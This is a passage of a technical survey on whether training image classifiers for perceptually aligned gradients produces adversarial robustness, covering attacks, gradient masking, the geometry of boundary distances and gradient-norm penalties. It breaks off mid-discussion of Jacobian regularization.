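# Whether training for perceptually aligned gradients yields adversarial robustness

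## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The derivative of a score with respect to the pixels is the *input gradient*. For each pixel, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score and how fast the score would rise. Because the gradient has the same shape as the picture, it can be displayed as one. With ordinary training it looks like static, but if training has made the network resistant to deliberately misleading images, it shows outlines and parts of the object. Moving the pixels of a picture step by step along such a network's gradient for "dog" then produces something dog-like. Researchers call these *perceptually aligned gradients* (PAG).

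Adversarially robust classifiers tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. It is less obvious whether training a classifier only to have such gradients makes it robust.

Training for perceptually aligned gradients produced at least partial adversarial robustness in several experiments. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) raised a network's accuracy under a standard attack from 0% to 55% without training it on attacked images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) reached 35% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, by pulling gradients toward the edges in each picture. Researchers still dispute whether perceptual alignment itself caused the robustness or something that accompanied it did. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness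 Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier research as linking robustness and alignment in both directions, which is a fair summary of the experimental results but doesn't settle the mechanism.

### Attacks and defences

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, one standard, undefended ImageNet network classified 84% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could shift each colour value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file records.

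A *threat model* defines what an attacker may do to an input. Ideally it would include every change that wouldn't alter a human observer's answer, but Ganz and colleagues point out that nobody can define that set rigorously. Researchers instead allow all perturbations δ whose norm is at most some bound ε (epsilon). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Common bounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. On ImageNet, the usual L-infinity bound is 4/255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε, and it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

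The workhorse attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big)$$

Here L is the classification loss, y is the true label, and α is the step size. Each step moves the image in the direction that most increases the loss, and the projection keeps the result inside the permitted set. A targeted version raises the score of a chosen wrong class instead.

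*Adversarial training* (AT) turns the attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a perturbation of each training image that gives a high loss, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks it was tested on. With only three PGD steps per image, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured almost four times the computing time of normal training. The extra computing time is one reason to care whether supervising gradients could replace this method.

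Because PGD follows gradients, a defence can make it fail by making the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called *gradient masking*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry's form of adversarial training was not among the seven.

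Masking can arise by accident, and the way it does so brings out a distinction that matters throughout this subject. Write z for the *logits*, the raw class scores, and p for the probabilities that the softmax function makes out of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss as

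$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the *loss gradient* vanishes however large the *logit gradients* are. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this state without changing any decision. In one published defence, the loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD failed until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

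*AutoAttack* is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

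### What counts as a perceptually aligned gradient

Under the working definition, a classifier has perceptually aligned gradients (PAG) if changing an image to raise the probability of a class adds features that people associate with that class. The usual test is to run targeted PGD with a far larger epsilon than any robustness benchmark allows and look at the resulting image. For example, if the original image shows a frog and the target class is "dog", the gradients pass if a dog's face begins to appear and fail if the frog only becomes grainy.

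*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an L2 bound of 1 for training on a subset of ImageNet and a bound of 40 for the pictures. On CIFAR-10 the bounds were 0.314 and 4.7. Perturbations as large as those used for the pictures can change what an image depicts, as intended. Their size also means that the test examines gradients along a whole path leading away from the starting image, whereas a training term that supervises gradients normally acts only at the training images.

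There is no agreed numerical measure of perceptual alignment, as Ganz and colleagues state. They add that there are countless equally good directions in which to make a frog more like a dog, so there is no single correct gradient to compare against. Judgements by eye also depend on how the images are generated. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) got more convincing pictures from the same network by maximising the target's logit than by minimising the cross-entropy loss.

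The name itself is loose. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, count three phenomena that go by it:

- gradients that highlight the relevant parts of an image;
- gradients that generate images when one follows them;
- gradients that look sharper after averaging over random noise.

They place Ganz and colleagues under the highlighting sense, although the check that Ganz and colleagues actually run is the generative one.

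Several papers have proposed ways to measure perceptual alignment. Srinivas and colleagues compare a classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, using a similarity measure that matches human judgement well. They call this comparison a proxy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlate the saliency map (the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel) with the edges in the picture. The correlation is about −0.45 for an ordinary network and +0.56 for robust ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a model's "perceptual manifold", rather than using the gradient at a given image. On that measure, even the most robust models score only slightly above a random baseline. These scores may rank models differently, so a claim that more alignment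 brings more robustness depends on the choice of score.

The word "perceptual" also needs caution, because most of the evidence consists of pictures that researchers judged themselves. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) treat the closeness of robust models to human intuition as a hypothesis that still needs confirming.

### The observations behind the question

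Tsipras and colleagues noticed the phenomenon while studying the drawbacks of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, training against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 87% and raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 58%. They then plotted the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks were concentrated on edges and other features a person would pick out. Large perturbations also often made the adversarially trained networks' inputs look like real members of another class.

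They argued that the permitted perturbations are chosen to be changes people ignore, so a network that learns to ignore them too must rely on something closer to what people see. On this account, the set of perturbations encodes a prior about human perception. They described these experiments as exploratory.

The obvious worry was that adversarial training leaves this mark for reasons of its own, since PGD on the training images is itself a process of following gradients. Kaur and colleagues tested another route to robustness, *randomized smoothing*, which replaces a network f by its average over Gaussian noise:

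$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)\,]$$

The smoothed classifier is mathematically guaranteed to keep the same decision within an L2 ball around the image, and the ball's radius grows with the gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities. The main network was trained on images with random noise added, never on adversarial ones. On ImageNet, 300 steps of targeted PGD with an L2 bound of 40 produced recognisable features of the target class for the smoothed classifier and for an adversarially trained network, but not for an ordinary one. Rebuilding the smoothed classifier on an adversarially trained base network hardly improved the pictures.

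So PAG is not unique to adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues also varied the noise level σ; raising it increases robustness but lowers accuracy. At high σ the attack tended to produce one coherent instance of the target, and at low σ it scattered fragments across the image. Alignment therefore seems to increase gradually with robustness, but a higher σ also makes the classifier average over a wider region, and averaging alone can make gradients look cleaner. Kaur and colleagues leave the root cause open.

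### Three readings of the link

Neither observation supports the converse, that classifiers with aligned gradients are robust. If robust classifiers always have aligned gradients, then a classifier without them is not robust, but one with them may or may not be. At least three explanations fit the facts so far, and telling them apart requires training a classifier for alignment alone.

Alignment may be a consequence of robustness. The explanation by Tsipras and colleagues seems to imply this, since it says that a model insensitive to small perturbations has only sensible features left to respond to, which makes its gradients look sensible. If so, training directly for aligned gradients should produce them at the training images but yield little or no robust accuracy under a strong attack.

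Alignment may instead cause robustness. Ganz and colleagues argue for this by analogy with human vision. People can tell which changes would turn a frog into a dog, and changes unrelated to those features do not sway them, so a classifier with the same ability should have some of the same stability. If that is right, robust accuracy should rise with alignment across different sources of target gradients. It should not rise when the training term is equally strong but the targets have no perceptual content.

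Perceptually aligned gradients (PAG) and adversarial robustness may also both be effects of a third property. The leading candidate is off-manifold robustness, meaning insensitivity to perturbations that lead away from the set of realistic images, which Srinivas and colleagues propose as the explanation of PAG. Training for alignment would then improve adversarial robustness only to the extent that the training method also strengthened the third property. Results would vary across methods, and it should be possible to build classifiers with aligned gradients and no adversarial robustness.

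A single positive result therefore counts against the consequence reading but does little to distinguish the other two. Distinguishing them requires controls with meaningless targets, or cases where a model has aligned gradients but isn't robust, or the reverse.

### What a fair test requires

The training must not include adversarially perturbed images. Training on them is adversarial training, so any robustness that results has a known source. Ganz and colleagues list excluding them among the conditions for avoiding circular reasoning when they present their experiment.

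The target gradients also cannot come from a *robust teacher*, a classifier that is already robust. Such gradients look meaningful to people, but they also carry information about where a robust classifier places its decision boundaries. A student trained to copy them might become robust because of that information, not because the gradients look meaningful.

The condition that is easiest to break unnoticed concerns the size of the gradient. A classifier whose loss changes slowly around an image is harder to fool with a small perturbation, whatever the gradient looks like. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the size of the loss gradient on clean ImageNet images and reached 51.6% robust accuracy, against 56.1% for adversarial training. An alignment term that happened to shrink gradients could thus produce a large effect having nothing to do with perception. Many experiments guard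 against this with a cosine loss, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$L_{\cos}(v,u) = 1 - \frac{v^{\top}u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|}$$

That removes any explicit pressure on gradient size, but gradients may still shrink as a side effect of training, so a careful experiment would also report their norms before and after training.

Finally, the attack must work even when a defence masks its gradients. Gradient supervision is especially prone to masking because it directly changes the gradients that PGD uses. A network could learn gradients that look right at each image but don't help an attacker find adversarial examples. Results from PGD alone are therefore weak evidence. The reasonable minimum is AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free component and which Croce and Hein themselves offer as a minimum, not as the ultimate attack. Athalye and colleagues also list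 warning signs to check, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, or an attack with unlimited perturbation size that still fails on some images. However, a defence can pass these checks and still owe its apparent robustness mainly to masking, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

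## What the direction of a gradient implies about robustness

Perceptual alignment describes the direction in which a classifier's gradient points, and robustness is the distance an attacker must move an image to change the classifier's decision. Elementary geometry shows under what conditions supervising that direction would have to make the classifier robust.

### The linearised distance to the boundary

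Let f(x) be a score whose sign decides between two classes, such as one class's logit minus the other's, and let g be its gradient at the image x. If f is roughly linear around x, a perturbation δ changes the score by about g·δ, and the decision flips once that change cancels f(x). A perturbation of fixed L2 length changes the score fastest when it runs straight along the gradient, so the nearest flip lies at a distance of

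$$d_2(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|_2}$$

For an L-infinity attacker, the *linearised distance to the boundary* is the absolute score |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of the score's gradient g. Such an attacker can change every pixel by ε and choose the sign of each change to suit the gradient, which moves the linearised score by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) also pairs the L-infinity norm with the L1 norm of the gradient in its robustness bounds.

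*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) gives the multiclass version below, where y is the predicted class. It uses only differences between logits.

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

The formula is exact if the network is linear between the input and the decision boundary. Most image classifiers consist of linear pieces, because their ReLU units leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, but the pieces are usually too small to reach the boundary. Etmann and colleagues therefore compared the formula's distances with those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the predicted class. They used 1,000 validation images each from ImageNet and MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), and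 the two distances correlated strongly on both datasets.

The direction of g does not appear in the formula. If two classifiers give an image the same score and their gradients at that image have the same length, their linearised distances are equal, even if one gradient looks like a dog and the other like static. Direction matters only when something fixes how far the image can move along a meaningful path before the decision changes.

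### How direction enters

Suppose that moving the image a distance D along a unit direction u flips the decision, where u is a change people would recognise, such as one that turns a frog into a dog. In the linear picture f(x) + D g·u = 0, and dividing by the length of g gives

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|_2}=D\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between u and the steepest path to the boundary. That path follows g or −g, depending on the sign of f(x). An attacker who takes it needs only cos θ times the distance that the recognisable change needs.

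Suppose D = 5 and ε = 0.5, a common bound for CIFAR-10. The nearest adversarial example is then at a distance of 0.1 if the cosine is 0.02, well within the attacker's reach, and at 1.0 if the cosine is 0.2, which is out of reach. The threshold is a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees, so a gradient can be almost perpendicular to the meaningful direction and still be aligned enough to keep adversarial examples out of reach. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

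L-infinity attacks are harder to resist on this account. The L-infinity distance is D cos θ times the ratio of the gradient's L2 norm to its L1 norm. On CIFAR-10, that ratio is 1 if only one colour value has a nonzero gradient and about 1/55 if the gradient is spread evenly over all of them. An L2 distance of 1.0 may then correspond to an L-infinity distance of 0.018, which is less than the usual bound of 8/255, or 0.031. For the same D and cos θ, a gradient concentrated on fewer pixels gives more protection against L-infinity attacks.

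The identity for a single image, and the numbers drawn from it, are deductions from the linear formula. Close relatives are in print. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, treated linear classifiers whose boundary passes midway between the average images of two classes. The distance from either average to the boundary is half the distance between the averages, times the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining them. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, proved a version for any two images of different classes:

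$$\rho(x_i)+\rho(x_j)=\|x_j-x_i\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

Here ρ is the distance to the boundary, and θ is the angle between the line joining the images and the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The theorem assumes that the classifier is linear around both images as far as the boundary, and that the boundary nearest to each image is the one between these two classes.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues first tested the relation on artificial data that nearly meet these conditions. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3. The theorem predicts an average distance of 0.15 times the cosine, and the measured ratios were between 0.148 and 0.151. For real images, they used a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained against a second network that judges its output) to estimate the smallest change that would turn each image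 into a member of the nearest other class. They then trained classifiers with a term that rewards a high cosine between the gradient and that change. The table gives results for four of their six datasets. *Squares* consists of artificial pictures of large and small squares, for which the correct direction is known without estimation. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so image distances are twice those on a scale from 0 to 1.

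| Dataset | Training | Mean cosine | L2 perturbation at which half the test set is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | ordinary | 0.659 | 0.099 |
| Spheres | alignment term | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Spheres | adversarial | 0.851 | 0.126 |
| Squares | ordinary | 0.026 | 16.5 |
| Squares | alignment term | 0.926 | 61.9 |
| Squares | adversarial | 0.222 | 61.3 |
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.075 | 2.19 |
| MNIST | alignment term | 0.592 | 3.55 |
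| MNIST | adversarial | 0.181 | 4.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | alignment term | 0.025 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.041 | 0.77 |

Rewarding alignment, without training on adversarial images, raised robustness on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 the tolerable perturbation roughly doubled, and the gradient-free Square Attack needed larger perturbations than PGD did, so gradient masking probably does not explain the gain there. This is evidence against the view that alignment is only a consequence of robustness. But on images, robustness was not proportional to alignment. On MNIST the cosine rose eightfold, while the tolerable perturbation rose by only 60%. On Squares, the alignment term and adversarial training gave almost the same robustness, with cosines of 0.93 and 0.22 respectively. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues infer that adversarial training also increases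 robustness in other ways, possibly by making networks more nearly linear around images.

### A two-dimensional example

An accurate classifier can have a badly aligned gradient. For example, if one class is at (1, 0) and the other is at (−1, 0), the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both classify the data perfectly. With either score, moving a point straight toward the other class flips the decision at x₁ = 0, so D = 1.

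The gradient of x₁ is (1, 0), which lies along the line between the classes. Its cosine is 1, and the distance to the boundary is 1. The gradient of x₁ + 10x₂ is (1, 10), and the cosine and the distance both fall to 1/√101, or about 0.1. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1) reaches the boundary, although the second coordinate carries no information about the class. If D stays at 1, changing the gradient from (1, 10) to (1, 0) makes the classifier about ten times as robust without changing any of its decisions on the data.

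This example is a case of what Tanay and Griffin call "boundary tilting". They showed that tilting a linear boundary by any amount along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications, but can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data. Few classifications change even if the data vary slightly in that direction. For normally distributed data whose variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of that across it, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of them. Tanay and Griffin also trained linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Under strong regularisation (a training penalty that favours small weights), the weight vector lay about 4 degrees from the line joining the class averages. Under weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, the weights looked like noise, and small perturbations fooled the classifier. Test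 error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so the best-aligned classifier was not the most accurate.

Ordinary training has no particular reason to remove the 10x₂ term. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered networks with one hidden layer and data that occupy only some of the available dimensions. Every update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights that points out of the data's subspace stays at its random starting value. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace then has a length of at least

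$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

where k/m is the share of hidden units that are active and ℓ/d is the share of dimensions that the data leave empty. If both shares are a half, the bound is about 0.35. They also proved, under further conditions on the network's size, that a small perturbation in the empty directions flips the decision, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs. Starting from smaller weights or penalising their size reduces the problem. Real images only approximate this setting, but 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, suitably chosen, hold 95% of its variance.

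*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same training, validation and test error and any desired explanation maps, including gradients. A classifier's accuracy on realistic images therefore does not determine its gradients, and a training term that supervises gradients adds information that the labels do not contain.

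### When the premises fail

The argument from alignment to robustness holds only if D stays large while the cosine rises, and accuracy does not ensure this. If a classifier labels a picture of a frog and a picture of a dog correctly, its decision must change somewhere on the line between them. D can therefore be no larger than the distance between the two pictures, but it can be much smaller. In the two-dimensional example, the score x₁ − 0.95 has a perfectly aligned gradient and classifies both points correctly, yet the boundary is only 0.05 away from (1, 0).

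When a linear classifier's boundary moves closer to one class, it moves the same distance away from the other. The point (−1, 0) is now 1.95 from the boundary, and the two distances still sum to 2, as the theorem for pairs of images requires. In a deep network, both classes can be close to the boundary, because a separate stretch of it can lie near each one.

It follows from the cap on D that, as long as the linear picture holds, the distance to the boundary cannot exceed the distance to a correctly classified image of another class multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line toward that image. The gradients of a classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore have at least some alignment with the differences between classes. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for averages over a dataset. This helps explain why robust classifiers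 have aligned gradients. Inferring robustness from alignment for a single image also requires a lower limit on D, which needs a separate justification.

Curvature can break the argument even when D is large, as an example constructed here by deduction shows. The score x₁(1 − 100x₂²) classifies both points correctly, and its gradient at each of them is exactly (1, 0), so the alignment is perfect. Moving straight toward the other class flips the decision only at a distance of 1, which is also the linearised distance. But the decision also flips at x₂ = ±0.1, so robustness is poor. The example also shows gradient masking, because an attack that starts exactly at the data point and follows the gradient stays on the line x₂ = 0 and misses this nearby boundary, while one that starts from a slightly shifted point finds it.

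Finlay and Oberman give a condition that takes curvature into account. They define a loss ℓ(x) as the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right one, so the decision is correct while ℓ is below zero. No perturbation of size ε can change the decision if

$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*}\ge\epsilon$$

where the norm is the one that matches the attack and ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within ε, at any image. A classifier meets the condition if it has a wide margin, a small gradient and little curvature. A term that rewards only a high cosine acts directly on none of these. If it improves robustness, it must do so through its effects on them.

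How much curvature matters depends on the network. Etmann and colleagues found close agreement between linearised and attacked distances in models they had trained with a penalty on gradient size. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared the two distances across six datasets and three kinds of training, and found them very similar in only a minority of cases.

The alignment may also fail to carry over from the training images to new ones. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, trained CIFAR-10 networks so that the loss gradient would point along the image. The cosine similarity between the two reached about 0.94 on training images but only 0.47 to 0.54 on test images. Their theoretical guarantee covers only perturbations perpendicular to the image, and only to first order.

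Their attack results fit these doubts. When they extended the alignment to the first three layers, accuracy was 75% under PGD but 19% under a stronger targeted attack, compared with 28% for an adversarially trained network. The drop from 75% to 19% suggests gradient masking. Their AutoAttack figures don't settle whether masking occurred, since they include 86% accuracy for an undefended network that the targeted attack alone reduced to zero.

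### When the image itself is the target

Etmann and colleagues studied a different kind of alignment, between a gradient and the image at which one computes it. Their measure is

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla z_y(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla z_y(x)\|_2}$$

which is the length of the image times the absolute cosine between image and gradient. A second version, α†, replaces the gradient of one logit by the gradient of f, the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of its nearest rival.

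For one family of networks the link to robustness is exact. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs), multiplying all pixel values by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Mathematicians call such functions positively homogeneous, and a theorem of Euler's gives f(x) = ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ for them. Substituting this into the linearised distance yields

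$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}=\alpha^{\dagger}(x)$$

This is the D cos θ identity with u as the direction in which the image fades to zero. D is then the image's whole length, because the score of a homogeneous network reaches zero exactly where the image does.

In such a network, alignment with the image and linearised robustness are the same quantity, so any training method that raises one also raises the other, but neither can cause the other. The equality holds in both fragile and robust networks and doesn't depend on any fact about perception. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating their measure with interpretability. The measure changes if one shifts or rescales the pixel values, and black background pixels in MNIST contribute nothing to the product of image and gradient even when the classifier relies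 on their being black.

Real networks have biases, which add a remainder β to each logit. The linearised distance is then at most the sum of α† and the absolute difference between the two remainders divided by the gradient's length. To see how much this matters, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned an ImageNet network with varying penalties on the loss gradient. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off roughly where the biases began to dominate the score.

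On MNIST, individual images with higher alignment also had larger distances to the decision boundary. On ImageNet, alignment and distance showed no visible correlation across individual images, even though median alignment and median distance rose together across models. The ImageNet gradients pointed against the image about as often as along it. Because the alignment measure ignores the sign, a rising median shows only that the projections of images onto gradients became larger in both directions. Alignment and robustness are therefore less close to equivalent in the kind of network where people first noticed perceptually aligned gradients.

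Etmann and colleagues suggested training for alignment directly, with the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|^2-\langle x,\nabla z_i(x)\rangle^2\right)$$

It is zero when the gradient is parallel to the image, but also when the gradient vanishes, so they warned that any gain in robustness might come from the pressure to make gradients small.

### Adding one function to every logit

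The penalty just described acts on the gradient of a single logit, as a saliency map usually does. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this gradient need not carry any information about the classifier's decisions. Take any function q(x) and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_i(x)=z_i(x)+q(x),\qquad \nabla\tilde z_i(x)=\nabla z_i(x)+\nabla q(x)$$

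Adding the same function q of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The loss and its gradient also stay the same. This holds at every possible input, including adversarial ones, so robustness cannot change. But every logit gradient changes by ∇q, which can be anything. Unlike adding q, the construction of Anders and colleagues preserves a classifier's behaviour only on the data, so it may alter how the classifier responds to attacks.

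It follows that one can give an undefended network aligned logit gradients without changing how easy it is to fool. Suppose q(x) = c‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is cx, is added to every logit. If c is large enough, every logit's gradient points almost exactly along the image, and the single-logit measure α comes close to its maximum. The same trick works for any target that all classes share, such as edge maps that do not depend on the class, because some smooth function has the required gradients at any finite set of training images. Choosing a noisy q instead makes the logit gradients of a robust classifier noisy without making it any less robust.

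Therefore, neither alignment of single-logit gradients nor robustness can entail the other, though the two may still be correlated in trained networks. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients have recognisable structure at all when training constrains them so little. Any answer has to come from what training does in practice, because the definition of a classifier does not determine that structure.

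The gradient that would have to be aligned is that of the logit difference z_y − z_j, where y is the predicted class and j is the rival class with the nearest decision boundary. A term q added to both logits cancels out of this difference. If the difference is linear in the input, its gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, and *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal (2021)* argues that the perpendicular is the only direction that faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision. To cover every possible attack, the corresponding gradient must be aligned for each rival class that an attacker could reach.

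The loss gradient is a partial substitute. Rearranging its formula for the true class y gives

$$\nabla L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(\nabla z_j-\nabla z_y)$$

which contains only differences between logits, so adding q leaves it alone. With two classes it always points along the gradient that matters. With more, it is a mixture that gives most weight to the likeliest wrong classes, and the class with the nearest boundary may not be among them. It also shrinks toward zero when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a sine wave of tiny height and very high frequency changes the loss by almost nothing and its gradient by a great deal. A wave of height 0.001 can shift the derivative at each pixel by as much as 10 if its frequency is 10,000.

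Training can also supervise the gradient of every logit, with a separate target for each class. If each gradient matches its target exactly, in both length and direction, then the differences between gradients also match the differences between targets. A cosine loss guarantees much less. Suppose two logits have gradients (10, 0.1, 1) and (10, −0.1, −1), and their targets are (10, 0.1, 0) and (10, −0.1, 0). Each gradient has a cosine of 0.995 with its target. But the difference between the gradients is (0, 0.2, 2) and the difference between the targets is (0, 0.2, 0), which have a cosine of only 0.1. When the targets for different classes are similar, the boundary can therefore be badly aligned even if each logit's gradient is almost perfectly aligned with its target. Supervising the difference directly, as Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did, avoids this problem, though D can still shrink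 and the boundary can still curve.

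## Penalties on the size and variation of gradients

The linearised distance to the boundary is a gap between two scores divided by the length of a gradient. Training that shortens the gradient while keeping the scores apart should therefore make a classifier more robust, whatever the gradient looks like. Training with a *gradient-norm penalty* does this without a perceptual target, so its results indicate how much robustness is available without one. On ImageNet, it gives most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. It also produces gradients that follow the outlines in the image, although the penalty has no term for outlines.

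### Early penalties

The idea is older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in the early 1990s, under the name *double backpropagation*, to help networks generalise. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing derivatives by working backwards through a network. A first pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. A second pass differentiates the size of that result with respect to the weights, so that training can reduce it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried this as a defence and minimised

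$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on three datasets of digits and letters and attacked them mainly with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The penalised networks resisted transferred images, meaning those crafted against other networks. They were much weaker against images crafted against themselves, as Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge, and λ was set to the value that worked best on transferred images. These results are weak evidence of robustness by current standards.

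What they saw in the gradients has aged better. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and easier to read than those of ordinary networks, and also than those of networks trained on FGSM images. As λ varied, readability tended to follow accuracy under FGSM. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people thought the wrong answer was the most plausible one for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network, against 2.0% for an ordinary network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The sample was small, and the differences in how often people found the network's mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. Still, this is close to the generative test of perceptual alignment, with outside judges, and the training had no perceptual target. (For the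 study, the penalty acted on a close relative of the loss gradient, computed with a uniform label instead of the true one.)

The loss gradient is only one combination of the logit gradients, whereas *Jacobian regularization* penalises the gradients of all the outputs. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), Jakubovitz and Giryes added this norm to the loss in an extra phase after ordinary training. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), Hoffman and colleagues minimised the squared norm and showed on MNIST that this enlarged the regions where the classifier's decision stays the same. Computing every row is slow when there are many classes, but one can estimate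 the norm from random combinations of the outputs. According to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one random combination per training step is enough in practice.

When the outputs are logits, a little algebra shows what this penalty acts on. With K classes and an average logit gradient ḡ,

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\,\|\bar g\|^2+\frac1K\sum_{i<j}\|\nabla z_i-\nabla z_j\|^2$$

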